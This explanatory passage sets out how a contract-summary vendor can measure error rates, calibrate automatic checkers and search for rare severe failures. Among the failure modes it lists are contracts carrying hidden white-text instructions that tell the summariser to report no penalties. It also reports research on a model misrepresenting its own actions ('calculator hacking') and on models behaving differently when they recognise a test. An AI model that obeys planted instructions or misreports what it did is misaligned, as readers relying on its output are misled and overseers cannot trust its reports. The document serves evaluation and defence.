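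The figure for omissions depends even more on the denominator. The clinicians marked 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%) as wrongly left out, and graded 286 of them as major. This denominator makes the rate look small, because much of any consultation doesn't belong in a note. Counted per note, there were 64 major omissions for every 100 notes. Although unsupported sentences were more often major than omissions were (44% against 17%), as Asgari and colleagues emphasise, there were more than three times as many major omissions as major unsupported sentences (286 against 84). A vendor who measured only fabrications would therefore miss most of the major errors.

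### Published error rates

The 1.47% is an average over 18 experiments of 25 notes each, in which the researchers tried different prompts and procedures to improve their own software, so it doesn't describe any single product. One experiment produced 4 major unsupported sentences and 24 major omissions, and a revised prompt reduced these to 1 and 10. In another experiment, GPT-4 extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from that list. Those notes had 25 major unsupported sentences and 47 major omissions. A vendor should therefore measure its summariser again after a change, even if it has changed only the instructions.

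The best-known public ranking comes from Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting hallucinations, its term for unsupported statements. Each model summarises more than 7,700 articles on subjects such as law, medicine, finance and technology, some as long as 32,000 tokens. Vectara's own automatic checker scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. In the first results, which predate newer models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, then new and much stronger at reasoning, had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were both above 10%. Rates were generally higher for long and complex articles, which is a reason to expect more errors in summaries of long contracts.

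The closest figures for omissions from contracts come from *ContractEval* (2025), which tested whether models could find clauses that create legal risks in commercial contracts. It measured how often a model answered "no related clause" when the contract contained one. The rate was 1.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.5% for Claude Sonnet 4, about 7% for two versions of GPT-4.1 and over 30% for one small open model. If a manager needed seven clauses and a model missed each one independently 2.5% of the time, 16% of its summaries would lack at least one. Summaries could well omit more, because the models in the study were given the type of clause to find, while a summariser has to select which clauses matter.

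These studies can't show which model or method is the most accurate, since each figure is a share of something different.

| Study | Headline figure | Share of what | Judged by | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | 1.47% | Sentences in medical notes | Clinicians | Separate figure |
| Vectara | 3.3% for the best model | Summaries of articles | Its own checker | Not included |
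| *ContractEval* | 1.1% for the best model | Searches for a clause that exists | Comparison with known clauses | The only error in this figure |

The documents, the length of the summaries and the threshold for an error also differ. Vectara limits summaries to a fifth of the article's length and leaves out articles that a model declines to summarise, so a model that refuses the hard ones could have a lower error rate. For this reason, Vectara also publishes the share of articles that each model summarised. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites a review of 30 such studies in which only two tested a model on data from outside the institutions that developed it. It also cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%, a range so wide that a published rate is little help in predicting the contract vendor's own.

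### The vendor's own estimate

The vendor's raters find material errors in 30 of the 500 summaries, and no severe errors. The estimated rate of material errors is 6%, with a Wilson interval of 4.2% to 8.4%. At 50,000 summaries a month, that means about 3,000 faulty summaries (with an interval of about 2,100 to 4,200), or 75 for the average customer. The estimate is above the vendor's limit of 5%, although the interval extends below it. Finding no severe errors is only weak evidence that the model meets the limit of 1 in 1,000, because 500 summaries are too few to test it.

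The interval accounts for chance in which summaries were sampled, but not for errors that both raters missed. Comparing the raters' separate marks gives a rough estimate of how many they missed. Suppose that before they compared notes, the first rater had found 26 of the 30 faulty summaries and the second 24, with 20 in common. The second rater found 20 of the first rater's 26, or 77%. If she also found 77% of all faulty summaries, there were about 31 in total, so the two of them missed about one. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. It assumes that the errors one rater misses are no harder than average for the other to find. But an exception deep in a schedule is hard for anyone to spot, so the true number of faulty summaries is probably higher.

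### How automatic checkers work

Marking 500 contracts twice is slow and expensive, and the vendor will want to know about the other 49,500 summaries. Many businesses already use one AI system to check another. *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) describes this practice in the UK and reports that 56% of business leaders surveyed had made a major decision based on an AI-generated insight that later proved wrong or misleading.

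An automatic checker assesses whether the source document supports the summary. Some checkers are small models trained for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. They need little compute and return a score. Others are general language models given written instructions, which can also explain their result and quote the faulty passage. Either kind can assess the whole summary at once or individual claims that another model has extracted from it.

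To turn faithfulness scores into an error rate, the vendor has to choose a threshold and find out what share of the summaries on each side of it are wrong. *Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) used a natural-language-inference model to score 1,800 summaries of clinical trials, written by three language models for three audiences. Giving the language models access to a database of medical research raised the average faithfulness score by 0.013. With so many summaries, this change was statistically significant ($p < 0.0001$), but it doesn't show how many fewer summaries would mislead a doctor or patient.

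A checker's sensitivity is the share of faulty summaries that it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound summaries that it passes. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, compared many checkers on four collections of summaries that people had marked. They used balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on which a coin toss scores 50%. No checker averaged as much as 78% across the four collections. The best score was 83% on summaries of meetings and 69% on the hardest collection, which consists of article summaries on which existing checkers had disagreed.

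The same researchers then gave a checker nine other summaries of the same article, with people's notes on the errors in each. The best version, which used OpenAI's o3-mini, flagged 322 of 396 summaries with unwanted errors and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 sound ones, a balanced accuracy of 84%. This method works well for a fixed benchmark, where many models summarise the same articles. It would be less useful to the contract vendor, because customers upload new contracts every day and nobody has annotated summaries of them for the checker to use.

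### What checkers get wrong

Peisakhovsky and colleagues tested how well four large language models could find the individual errors in a summary. The best reached an F1 score of 0.67, where 1 would mean that it found every error and raised no false alarms. The models had two main weaknesses. They often flagged missing details as errors, even though they were told to check only what the summary stated. They also tended to accept true statements that were absent from the source document. For example, a model checking a contract summary might accept a claim that the supplier must replace faulty goods because most suppliers must, even if this contract contains no such duty.

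Any summary leaves out most of its source, so flagging every missing detail is not a reliable way to find omissions. The vendor has to tell the checker which details the reader needs, and can do so by giving it the raters' checklist and asking about each item separately. For a renewal clause, the vendor would ask whether the contract contains one and whether the summary reports it correctly. The vendor should then measure the checker's accuracy on omissions separately from its accuracy on fabrications.

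According to *LongNovel* (2026), a benchmark built from texts of 16,000 to 100,000 tokens, older checkers often miss errors in long documents because they can read only a short passage at a time. Developers can get around this limit by retrieving the passages most similar to each claim, but these may lack the context that connects them. For example, a checker that retrieved a contract's original notice clause but not the amendment would approve a summary that gave the old notice period.

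A language model may also favour text like its own. Liu and colleagues had five models judge one another's summaries, but left out each model's judgements of its own work. They found that including these judgements reversed some comparisons between human and model summaries. The vendor should therefore choose a checker from a different developer than its summariser's. Small changes in the checker's instructions can also have unexpected effects. In *Real-World Summarization*, asking models to be more lenient and showing them an example of a correct passage made them mark more errors.

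### What people get wrong

All these accuracy figures depend on human labels being correct, but people miss errors too. Peisakhovsky and colleagues had a language model suggest possible errors in 500 summaries that earlier annotators had labelled as consistent with their sources, then reviewed the suggestions themselves. They confirmed errors in 128 of the summaries (26%).

*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined two well-known collections of expert-labelled news summaries. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the summaries, and two people reviewed cases in which the models and the original label did not all agree. In the smaller collection of 235 summaries, the share with errors rose from 51.9% to 56.2%. If the reviewers' final decisions are taken as correct, the published percentages imply the following counts.

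| Judge | Errors missed, out of 132 faulty summaries | False alarms, out of 103 sound summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Original experts | 16 | 6 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 22 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 | 1 |

In the larger collection, the share rose from 18.4% to about 20.5%, but the reviewers examined only 100 of the 242 disputed cases and assumed the rest were similar.

The comparison probably makes the models look more accurate than they are. The reviewers, who were two of the researchers, could see each model's explanation, and a confident explanation can persuade people even when it is wrong. They also never reviewed the summaries on which the experts and both models agreed, so a summary is still labelled as sound if the experts and both models missed its error. Still, these biases don't easily explain the 16 errors missed in a collection where three experts had labelled every sentence.

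The contract vendor can use a checker to find errors its raters missed, as long as the raters finish their own marking first. A third lawyer then receives each disputed claim with the relevant clauses, but isn't told who or what flagged it. The vendor should also send this lawyer some claims that nobody flagged, to discourage them from agreeing with every flag. If this step finds more faulty summaries, the measured rate will rise, and the vendor can't fairly compare it with an earlier rate measured without the step.

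### Correcting a checker's count

Suppose the vendor runs a checker on a full month of summaries and it flags 9% of them. That figure includes false alarms and leaves out the errors the checker missed, so the vendor has to correct it to estimate the error rate. To do this, the vendor needs the checker's sensitivity and specificity, which it can estimate from the 500 summaries that people have marked. The checker flags 21 of the 30 faulty summaries, a sensitivity of 70%, and passes about 95% of the 470 sound ones, which is its specificity.

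If $p$ is the true error rate, the flagged rate $f$ consists of the faulty summaries that the checker catches and the sound ones that it wrongly flags:

$$f = \text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{f + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{0.09 + 0.95 - 1}{0.70 + 0.95 - 1} = \frac{0.04}{0.65} \approx 6.2\%$$

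*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula in the same way. Statisticians call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test.

The checker flags 4,500 of the 50,000 summaries. About 2,150 of these are faulty and 2,350 are sound, so more than half of the flags are false alarms. The checker also misses about 920 faulty summaries, so the vendor can't fix its error rate just by withholding every flagged summary.

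*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the raw flagged rate can be too high or too low. Its formulas estimate the share of correct outputs, so sensitivity and specificity must be swapped to estimate the share of errors. The vendor's checker overstates the error rate when the true rate is below 14.3% and understates it when the true rate is above that.

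### How uncertain the correction is

A sensitivity of 21 out of 30 is a rough estimate, with a Wilson interval of 52% to 83%. With everything else unchanged, the true error rate would be 8.5% at a sensitivity of 52% and 5.1% at 83%.

Specificity has an even larger effect, although the vendor knows it more precisely. Its interval, based on 470 sound summaries, is about 92.6% to 96.6%. The corrected error rate is 2.6% at the lower end, where false alarms account for most of the flags, and 8.4% at the upper end. When nearly all summaries are sound, a small change in the share of them that the checker wrongly flags greatly changes the total number of flags.

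Lee and colleagues give an interval that combines the uncertainty in the flagged rate, the sensitivity and the specificity. For the vendor it runs from 2.9% to 9.6%. This is wider than the interval of 4.2% to 8.4% from the 500 marked summaries alone, even though the checker has processed 100 times as many. Running the checker on more summaries would hardly narrow the interval, because chance variation in the flagged rate contributes less than 2% of the variance. Narrowing it would take more human marking. To estimate a sensitivity of about 70% to within 5 percentage points either way, the vendor would need about 320 faulty summaries. At an error rate of 6%, people would have to mark more than 5,000 summaries to find that many. Collecting faulty summaries from those the checker flags would be quicker, but it would leave out the ones the checker misses.

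Another method, PPI++, makes better use of the human marks. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives it in this form:

$$\hat{p} = \text{human rate in the sample} + \lambda \times (\text{flagged rate overall} - \text{flagged rate in the sample})$$

The method starts from the 6% that people found and uses the checker only to adjust for a sample that was easier or harder than the rest of the month. The weight $\lambda$ depends on how closely the checker's flags follow the human marks, and for the vendor's checker it is about 0.45. If the checker flagged 9% of the sample but 11% of the whole month, the estimate would rise to 6.9%. If it flagged 9% of both, the estimate would stay at 6%, but the interval would be about a sixth narrower than the one from human marking alone, without the vendor having to mark any more contracts.

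### Using the checker on a new summariser

A checker's sensitivity and specificity, measured on one version of the summariser, may not hold for later versions. Lee and colleagues show that their correction remains valid when the mix of easy and hard cases changes, provided that the checker's verdict depends only on whether the output is correct. Fiedler objects that this condition often fails, because different models make different kinds of mistakes and some are harder to spot.

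Fiedler measured this with Youden's $J$, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. It is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for a useless one and 0.65 for the contract vendor's. Fiedler had language models judge two other models' answers to questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. In mathematics, one judge had a $J$ of 0.64 for the first model's answers and 0.67 for the second's, so using the same correction for both would do little harm. In biology, the same judge had a $J$ of 0.18 for the first model's answers and 0.53 for the second's. When Fiedler applied one correction to both models in a subject like this, one comparison rated the wrong model as better with high confidence.

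The contract vendor could make the same mistake. Suppose a new summariser makes material errors in 8% of its summaries, but writes so smoothly that the checker catches only 40% of them. With specificity still at 95%, the checker flags 7.8% of summaries, down from 9%. The old correction converts this to an error rate of 4.3%, below the 5% limit, even though the summariser has become worse. The risk is greatest if the vendor used the checker's verdicts to train the new summariser or to choose between versions, because the remaining errors will tend to be those the checker misses.

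Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for each model, with its interval, before trusting a corrected comparison. For the vendor, this means having people mark a new random sample whenever the summariser changes. The checker is still useful between these tests, since a sudden rise in flags is a good reason for someone to read the summaries. Google Cloud's *Summarization automatic evaluation*, a guide to a tool that scores summaries of customer conversations, reports that checking hundreds of conversations takes 20 to 30 minutes. It also advises users to audit a small sample by hand. If 6% of summaries contain errors, an audit of 50 would include about three faulty ones. That is enough to reveal a checker that doesn't work at all, but far too few to estimate how many errors it misses.

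## Searching for rare and severe failures

The vendor's raters found no severe errors in 500 randomly chosen summaries, but a random sample of that size will usually miss a rare failure. If a severe error occurs once in 5,000 summaries, nine out of ten such samples contain none, even though the customers receive ten of these errors every month.

### The rule of three

A simple formula gives the highest error rate that is still plausible after a clean test. If a share $p$ of all summaries contains a severe error, each randomly chosen summary has a probability of $1-p$ of being free of one, and $n$ independent summaries are all free of one with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have a probability of only 5%:

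$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step works because $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons for samples of more than 30 in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. Some surgeons were claiming that their keyhole operations had no complications.

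With no severe errors in 500 summaries, the upper bound on the severe error rate is 0.6%, or 300 summaries a month. This bound is six times the vendor's limit of 1 in 1,000.

| Summaries checked, none with a severe error | 95% upper bound | Severe errors a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% | 300 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 every two months |

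The true rate may be far lower than the bound. Drug companies face this problem when patients report a side effect that never appeared in the trials. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance tells companies to base the side effect's frequency on 3 divided by the number of trial patients, which can make it look more common than it is. The same article notes that the rule also applies to subgroups. A random sample of 500 contracts includes about 25 amended ones, and if none of their summaries has a severe error, the rate for amended contracts could still be as high as 11%.

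To show that its summariser meets the limit of 1 severe error in 1,000 summaries, the vendor would need to check 3,000 summaries and find no severe errors. A summariser with half that error rate, 1 in 2,000, would still fail this test 78% of the time. The vendor can make the test fairer by allowing one severe error in about 4,700 summaries, or two in about 6,300, as long as it chooses how many errors to allow before testing starts.

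The formula also assumes that raters notice every severe error. If they notice only a share $s$ of them, the bound rises to $3/(sn)$. If raters notice 80% of severe errors and find none in a sample of 500, the bound is 0.75%, or 375 severe errors a month.

### The Pieces Technologies case

Pieces Technologies, which sells software that summarises hospital patients' conditions and treatment for medical staff, advertised a severe-error rate far lower than the contract vendor could reach. It had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. The company claimed a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000. These two rates are equal, so a hospital could distinguish the claims only if it knew how Pieces defined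 "critical" and "severe".

In September 2024, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces. In his press release, he called the metrics "likely inaccurate" and warned that they may have deceived hospitals about the accuracy and safety of the company's products. At least four major Texas hospitals had been giving Pieces their patients' data in real time. Texas alleged that the company's claims broke the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act, according to the law firm WilmerHale in *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024).

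The settlement took the form of an "assurance of voluntary compliance" and imposed no financial penalty. For five years, Pieces must either define any accuracy metric it uses in marketing and explain how it calculated the figure, or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. The company may not misrepresent its products' accuracy or its testing methods. It must tell customers about harmful uses and about any limitations it knows of or could reasonably discover, and document the types of data and models behind its products. Healthcare Dive adds that Pieces must accept compliance monitoring and that it can ask to end the agreement after one year.

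Pieces denied wrongdoing and maintained that its published rate was accurate. Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024) lists its objections to the press release. The company pointed out that the agreement covered only how it reported hallucination rates and did not mention safety, and said it saw no evidence that the public had been at risk. It argued that the industry had no standard way to classify hallucinations in summaries of hospital care, and that Pieces had spent years building one. Smarter Technologies, a healthcare software company, has since acquired Pieces.

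A spokesperson for the company told Healthcare Dive that the system selected summaries at random and a second AI system compared them with the medical records, flagging any that might contain a severe hallucination. A physician then reviewed the flagged summaries.

By the rule of three, showing that severe errors occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000 summaries requires about 300,000 summaries with no severe errors. Pieces had produced enough summaries to support such a claim, but the physicians saw only those flagged by the second AI system, so the result depended on how many severe errors that system missed. If it caught 70% of them, as the contract vendor's checker does with material errors, Pieces would have needed about 430,000 summaries. The 70% figure would be hard to establish because, at the advertised error rate, 300,000 summaries contain fewer than three severe errors on average, which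 is too few to test a checker. Pieces would have had to plant errors in summaries and count how many the system caught.

The press release does not give a rate that the Attorney General considered correct, and his office did not answer Healthcare Dive's question about how it had investigated. It is therefore unclear whether the advertised figure was false or only lacked enough evidence. The settlement's main remedy is sensible either way, because a hospital that knows the definition and the number of summaries checked can calculate the bound itself.

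For the contract vendor, 300,000 summaries is six months of output. At 15 minutes each, checking them would take 75,000 hours.

### Failure-mode sampling

The vendor can learn more from the same amount of reading by using failure-mode sampling, which concentrates on documents where it expects a particular kind of failure. This works because the value of a clean result depends on how much more probable that result is for a safe model than for an unsafe one, as Kaur (2026) explains in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a paper from a security company's research lab.

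Suppose 5% of contracts have been amended, and the summariser makes severe errors only in those. The vendor wants to know whether it makes them in 4% of amended contracts or in 0.4%. A random sample of 500 contracts would show no severe errors 37% of the time at the higher rate and 90% of the time at the lower rate, so a clean result is only about 2.5 times as probable at the lower rate. If the vendor instead tests 250 amended contracts, a clean result is about 10,000 times as probable at the lower rate.

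Kaur cautions that a test case gives no evidence of whether a model is safe if safe and unsafe models fail it equally often. One example would be a scan so poor that nobody could read the notice period.

The vendor starts by listing the failures it suspects. Engineers have a formal method for this called failure mode, effects and criticality analysis, in which they list the ways a system could fail, what each failure would cause and how serious that would be. Bednarczyk, Gaudet-Blavignac and Lovis (2026), in *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI*, adapted it to AI summaries of patient records. A list for contracts might begin like this:

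| Suspected failure | In the contract | In the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped negation | The customer may not cancel in the first five years | The customer may cancel in the first five years |
| Wrong party | The supplier may leave on 30 days' notice | The customer may leave on 30 days' notice |
| Superseded clause | An amendment adds a minimum purchase | No minimum purchase |
| Merged documents | One file holds two contracts with the same supplier | The price of one and the term of the other |
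| Lost condition | Cancellation is free once the customer has bought 10,000 units | Cancellation is free |
| Hidden instruction | White text on a white page tells the model to report no penalties | No penalties |

Next, the vendor looks for real contracts in which each failure could occur. A text search for "unless", "provided that" and "shall not" will find many conditions and negations, and customers' file names often reveal amendments. Real contracts are better than invented ones because they keep the awkward layout and drafting that may cause the failure. The vendor will probably have to write its own test cases for hidden instructions, since few customers will have uploaded contracts that contain them.

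The tester then changes one fact at a time, for example by taking a contract that the summariser handles correctly and replacing "may cancel" with "may not cancel". If the new summary still says that the customer may cancel, the summariser has failed, and the tester knows which words it failed on. Marking is also much faster, because the rater knows the right answer in advance and has to check only one statement. The tester must check that the altered term doesn't also appear elsewhere, such as in a schedule, or the contract will contradict itself.

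Varying a single detail can expose unexpected failures. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) turned school mathematics problems into templates and changed the names and numbers to produce about 100,000 versions of each. The models they tested got nearly all of them right, but the errors clustered on particular values. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of one small OpenAI model's errors occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In another problem, 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's errors occurred when an area was 35, and the model repeatedly failed to multiply 35 by 43.

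A summariser might have similar weak points, such as failing when a notice period is written as "one quarter" instead of "90 days". The evidence comes from small models and problems with a single correct number, so it gives the vendor a reason to vary such details when testing but doesn't show which ones matter.

### Repeating the same test

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it can summarise the same contract correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. If a contract's summary contains a severe error in 10% of runs, a single run will miss the problem 90% of the time, while 20 runs will reveal it 88% of the time.

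*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows that testing a model once on each request can miss harmful answers that repeated sampling would find. The researchers sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models trained to refuse them. When Llama 3.1 8B gave only its most probable answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Rewording a request without trying to trick the model could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

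A few runs are enough to find out how a model usually behaves. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that the classification from a single run differed from the majority result of 20 runs for about 7.5% of prompts. Using three runs reduced this to 5% or less. But a majority vote would hide the occasional severe error that the contract vendor is looking for.

Setting the model's temperature to zero, which makes it choose the most probable word each time, may not solve the problem. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) still recorded failures in about 5.5% of runs at that setting. All three papers concern refusals of harmful requests, and errors in summaries may vary between runs by more or less than refusals do. The vendor can find out with a small test, running 50 of its difficult contracts 20 times each.

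The rule of three assumes independent summaries, so 20 runs on each of 50 contracts don't count as 1,000 summaries. If severe errors depend mostly on the contract, 20 clean runs on each provide little more evidence about other contracts than one clean run on each would, and the upper bound on the rate of severe errors stays near 6%.

### From a failure to a rate

A single severe error proves that a failure can happen, and engineers can start to fix it straight away, but it is very weak evidence of how often customers will meet it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a tester who searches hard enough can find failures that are too rare to occur in practice, and can miss common ones by searching in the wrong place.

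The vendor estimates the overall rate of severe errors by weighting each stratum's rate by its share of real volume, as it does for material errors. For cases that testers build, the vendor first has to measure how often similar cases occur in real use. Suppose testers hide instructions in 100 contracts and the summariser obeys them in 30. The vendor then scans a month of uploads for white or very small text and finds hidden instructions in 5 of 50,000 contracts. The estimate is 30% of 5, or 1.5 failures a month. This figure could rise quickly, because a supplier who learns that the trick works has a reason to use it again.

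A failure rate also doesn't measure the size of each loss. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) treats the probability of a failure, the rate of an event and its expected severity as three separate things to assess. The vendor's raters should therefore record the likely loss from each severe error, because ten summaries that each lose a customer a week's work may matter less than one that leaves a customer's factory without parts.

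### The contract example

The vendor tests 250 amended contracts and 250 others. Ten summaries of amended contracts contain severe errors, a rate of 4%, and none of the other summaries do. Amended contracts make up 5% of volume, so the overall rate is

$$0.05 \times 4\% + 0.95 \times 0\% = 0.2\%$$

That is about 100 severe errors a month, twice the vendor's limit. It is not surprising that the earlier random sample of 500 contained none, because at a severe error rate of 0.2% a sample of that size has a 37% chance of containing no severe errors ($(1-0.002)^{500} \approx 0.37$).

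The ten errors are also useful to the engineers. If eight of them involve amendments that replace a whole table of prices, the vendor can sample more contracts of that kind, confirm the pattern and fix the problem. Collecting ten severe errors by random sampling would have taken about 5,000 summaries.

The estimate is still uncertain, with a Wilson interval for amended contracts of 2.2% to 7.2%, or 55 to 180 severe errors a month. Even the low end is slightly above the limit of 50, so the vendor has fairly good evidence that the summariser fails.

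The upper bound for the whole workload is much looser because of the ordinary contracts, where the raters found no severe errors in 250 summaries. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the severe error rate for these contracts at 1.2%. They make up 95% of volume, so they could contain up to 570 severe errors a month, in addition to the 100 already estimated. A random sample of 500 with no severe errors would have given a tighter upper bound of 300 a month, since nearly all of its contracts would have been ordinary ones.

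To reduce the ordinary contracts' part of the bound to 50 a month, the vendor would have to check 2,850 summaries of ordinary contracts and find no severe errors. A purely random test requires 3,000. Failure-mode sampling makes it much easier to find and measure a suspected failure, but it barely reduces the work of ruling out failures that nobody suspected. If the vendor can't check that many summaries, it can report the looser bound or keep risky contracts away from the summariser.

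### Faster ways to estimate a rare failure

Importance sampling is a general statistical method that makes rare events more frequent in a test and then corrects for the change. The stratified calculation is a simple version. Kim and colleagues used a program that learned which values caused errors, tested those values more often, and weighted each result by its real frequency divided by its frequency in the test. In the best case, random testing needed 156 times as many runs to give equally precise results. However, they left out combinations of model and problem with too few observed failures, so the method needs some failures to start from.

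Angell and colleagues applied the same idea to the model instead of its input. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, sampled from it and corrected for the change. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that leaves the model unaltered and directs more computation to partly written answers that seem to be heading towards the failure.

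These methods need a quick, automatic way to recognise a failure, but recognising a severe error in a contract summary often takes a lawyer. Some also need access to the model's internals, which a vendor that rents another company's model will not have. The methods can also fail without warning. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which deals with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, reports that one kind of importance sampling often finds no input that triggers the rarest outputs and then returns an estimate of zero.

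### Forecasting from a small test

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to predict failures that had not yet appeared in any test. Their method uses the probability that an input will cause a failure, even if it has not caused one yet. For example, the model may summarise two contracts correctly in a test, but have a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a severe error each time it summarises the first and a 1 in 10,000 chance for the second. The pattern among the riskiest test contracts can indicate how risky the worst contract in a much larger set will be.

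For each test input, the researchers estimate the probability $p$ of the bad output and convert it into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises as $p$ rises. For the highest scores, the logarithm of $S(\psi)$, the share of inputs that score above $\psi$, tends to fall along a straight line:

$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it. One input in $n$ scores above the level where $S = 1/n$, so the forecast for that level is $\psi_n = -(\log n + b)/a$.

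Suppose one contract in 100 has at least a 0.01% chance of a severe error on each run, and one in 1,000 has at least a 0.1% chance. If $p$ is that chance, $-\log p$ falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9, when the number of contracts grows tenfold. If it keeps falling by a quarter with each tenfold increase, the riskiest of the vendor's 50,000 monthly contracts will have about a 1.4% chance of a severe error on each run.

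Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by much more than a factor of ten. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and was too low 72% of the time.

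The forecasts depend on the test inputs coming from the same distribution as the real ones. Jones and colleagues state this assumption but did not test what happens when it fails. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that a forecast can go badly wrong even when the assumption holds. For the forecast to be accurate, the line must also stay straight well beyond the test data, and the test set must happen to include the kinds of input that cause the worst failures. On real user messages marked as toxic, the method underestimated the highest risk of an offensive reply for all eleven models tested. In one example, the forecast was too low by a factor of more than 60.

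The same thing could easily happen with contracts. If one file in 5,000 contains two contracts by mistake, a random test of 500 will probably include none, but customers will upload ten such files a month. A line fitted to the other contracts contains no information about these files. Schwarzer and Niekum suggest training the model so that its worst failures follow the line more closely. This training reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings and by a median factor of about 3 on the toxic messages.

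Measuring a 0.1% chance on one contract is also difficult in practice, because the vendor needs thousands of runs and a way to check them all. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this by calculating the probability that the model would write one particular harmful text. The vendor could do the same for a false sentence such as "The customer may cancel at any time" if it has access to the model's word probabilities, but the calculation would miss every other wording of the same error. At present the method seems more useful for deciding which contracts to examine than for showing that a summariser meets a limit of 1 in 1,000.

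### Simulating a month of use

A vendor with a summariser already in service can also run the new version on past requests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this for ChatGPT. The researchers took real conversations from an earlier model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message. They had the new model write the next reply, then used an automatic grader to count instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour and predict their rates after release. Once the model was released, they ran the same grader on real traffic to check the predictions. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

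When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. On the types of misbehaviour where the researchers could compare it with OpenAI's usual test, a collection of difficult prompts, the simulation was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the usual test. For GPT-5.4, though, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, mainly because many rates hardly changed.

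The largest error was in predicting "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated system and the real one. The researchers calculate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

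The simulation also reduced the risk that the model would recognise a test and behave differently. When the researchers asked a model to tell tests from real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of the samples from traditional tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was close to that for real conversations.

Contract summaries are easier to simulate than chat, because each one is a single reply to a single file. With its customers' permission, the vendor can run last month's 50,000 contracts through the new summariser before releasing it. OpenAI's accuracy figures don't carry over directly, since the study excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files, and all of the vendor's work involves both.

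Finding the errors is harder than generating the summaries. If severe errors occur at the limit of 1 in 1,000, the 50,000 new summaries would contain 50. The vendor's checker flags about 4,500 summaries a month, and if it catches severe errors as often as material ones, lawyers would have to read all 4,500 to find 35 of the 50. Narrow questions drawn from the list of suspected failures, such as whether the contract contains a minimum purchase the summary omits, should produce fewer false alarms. Even a full month of summaries can miss the rarest failures. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million.

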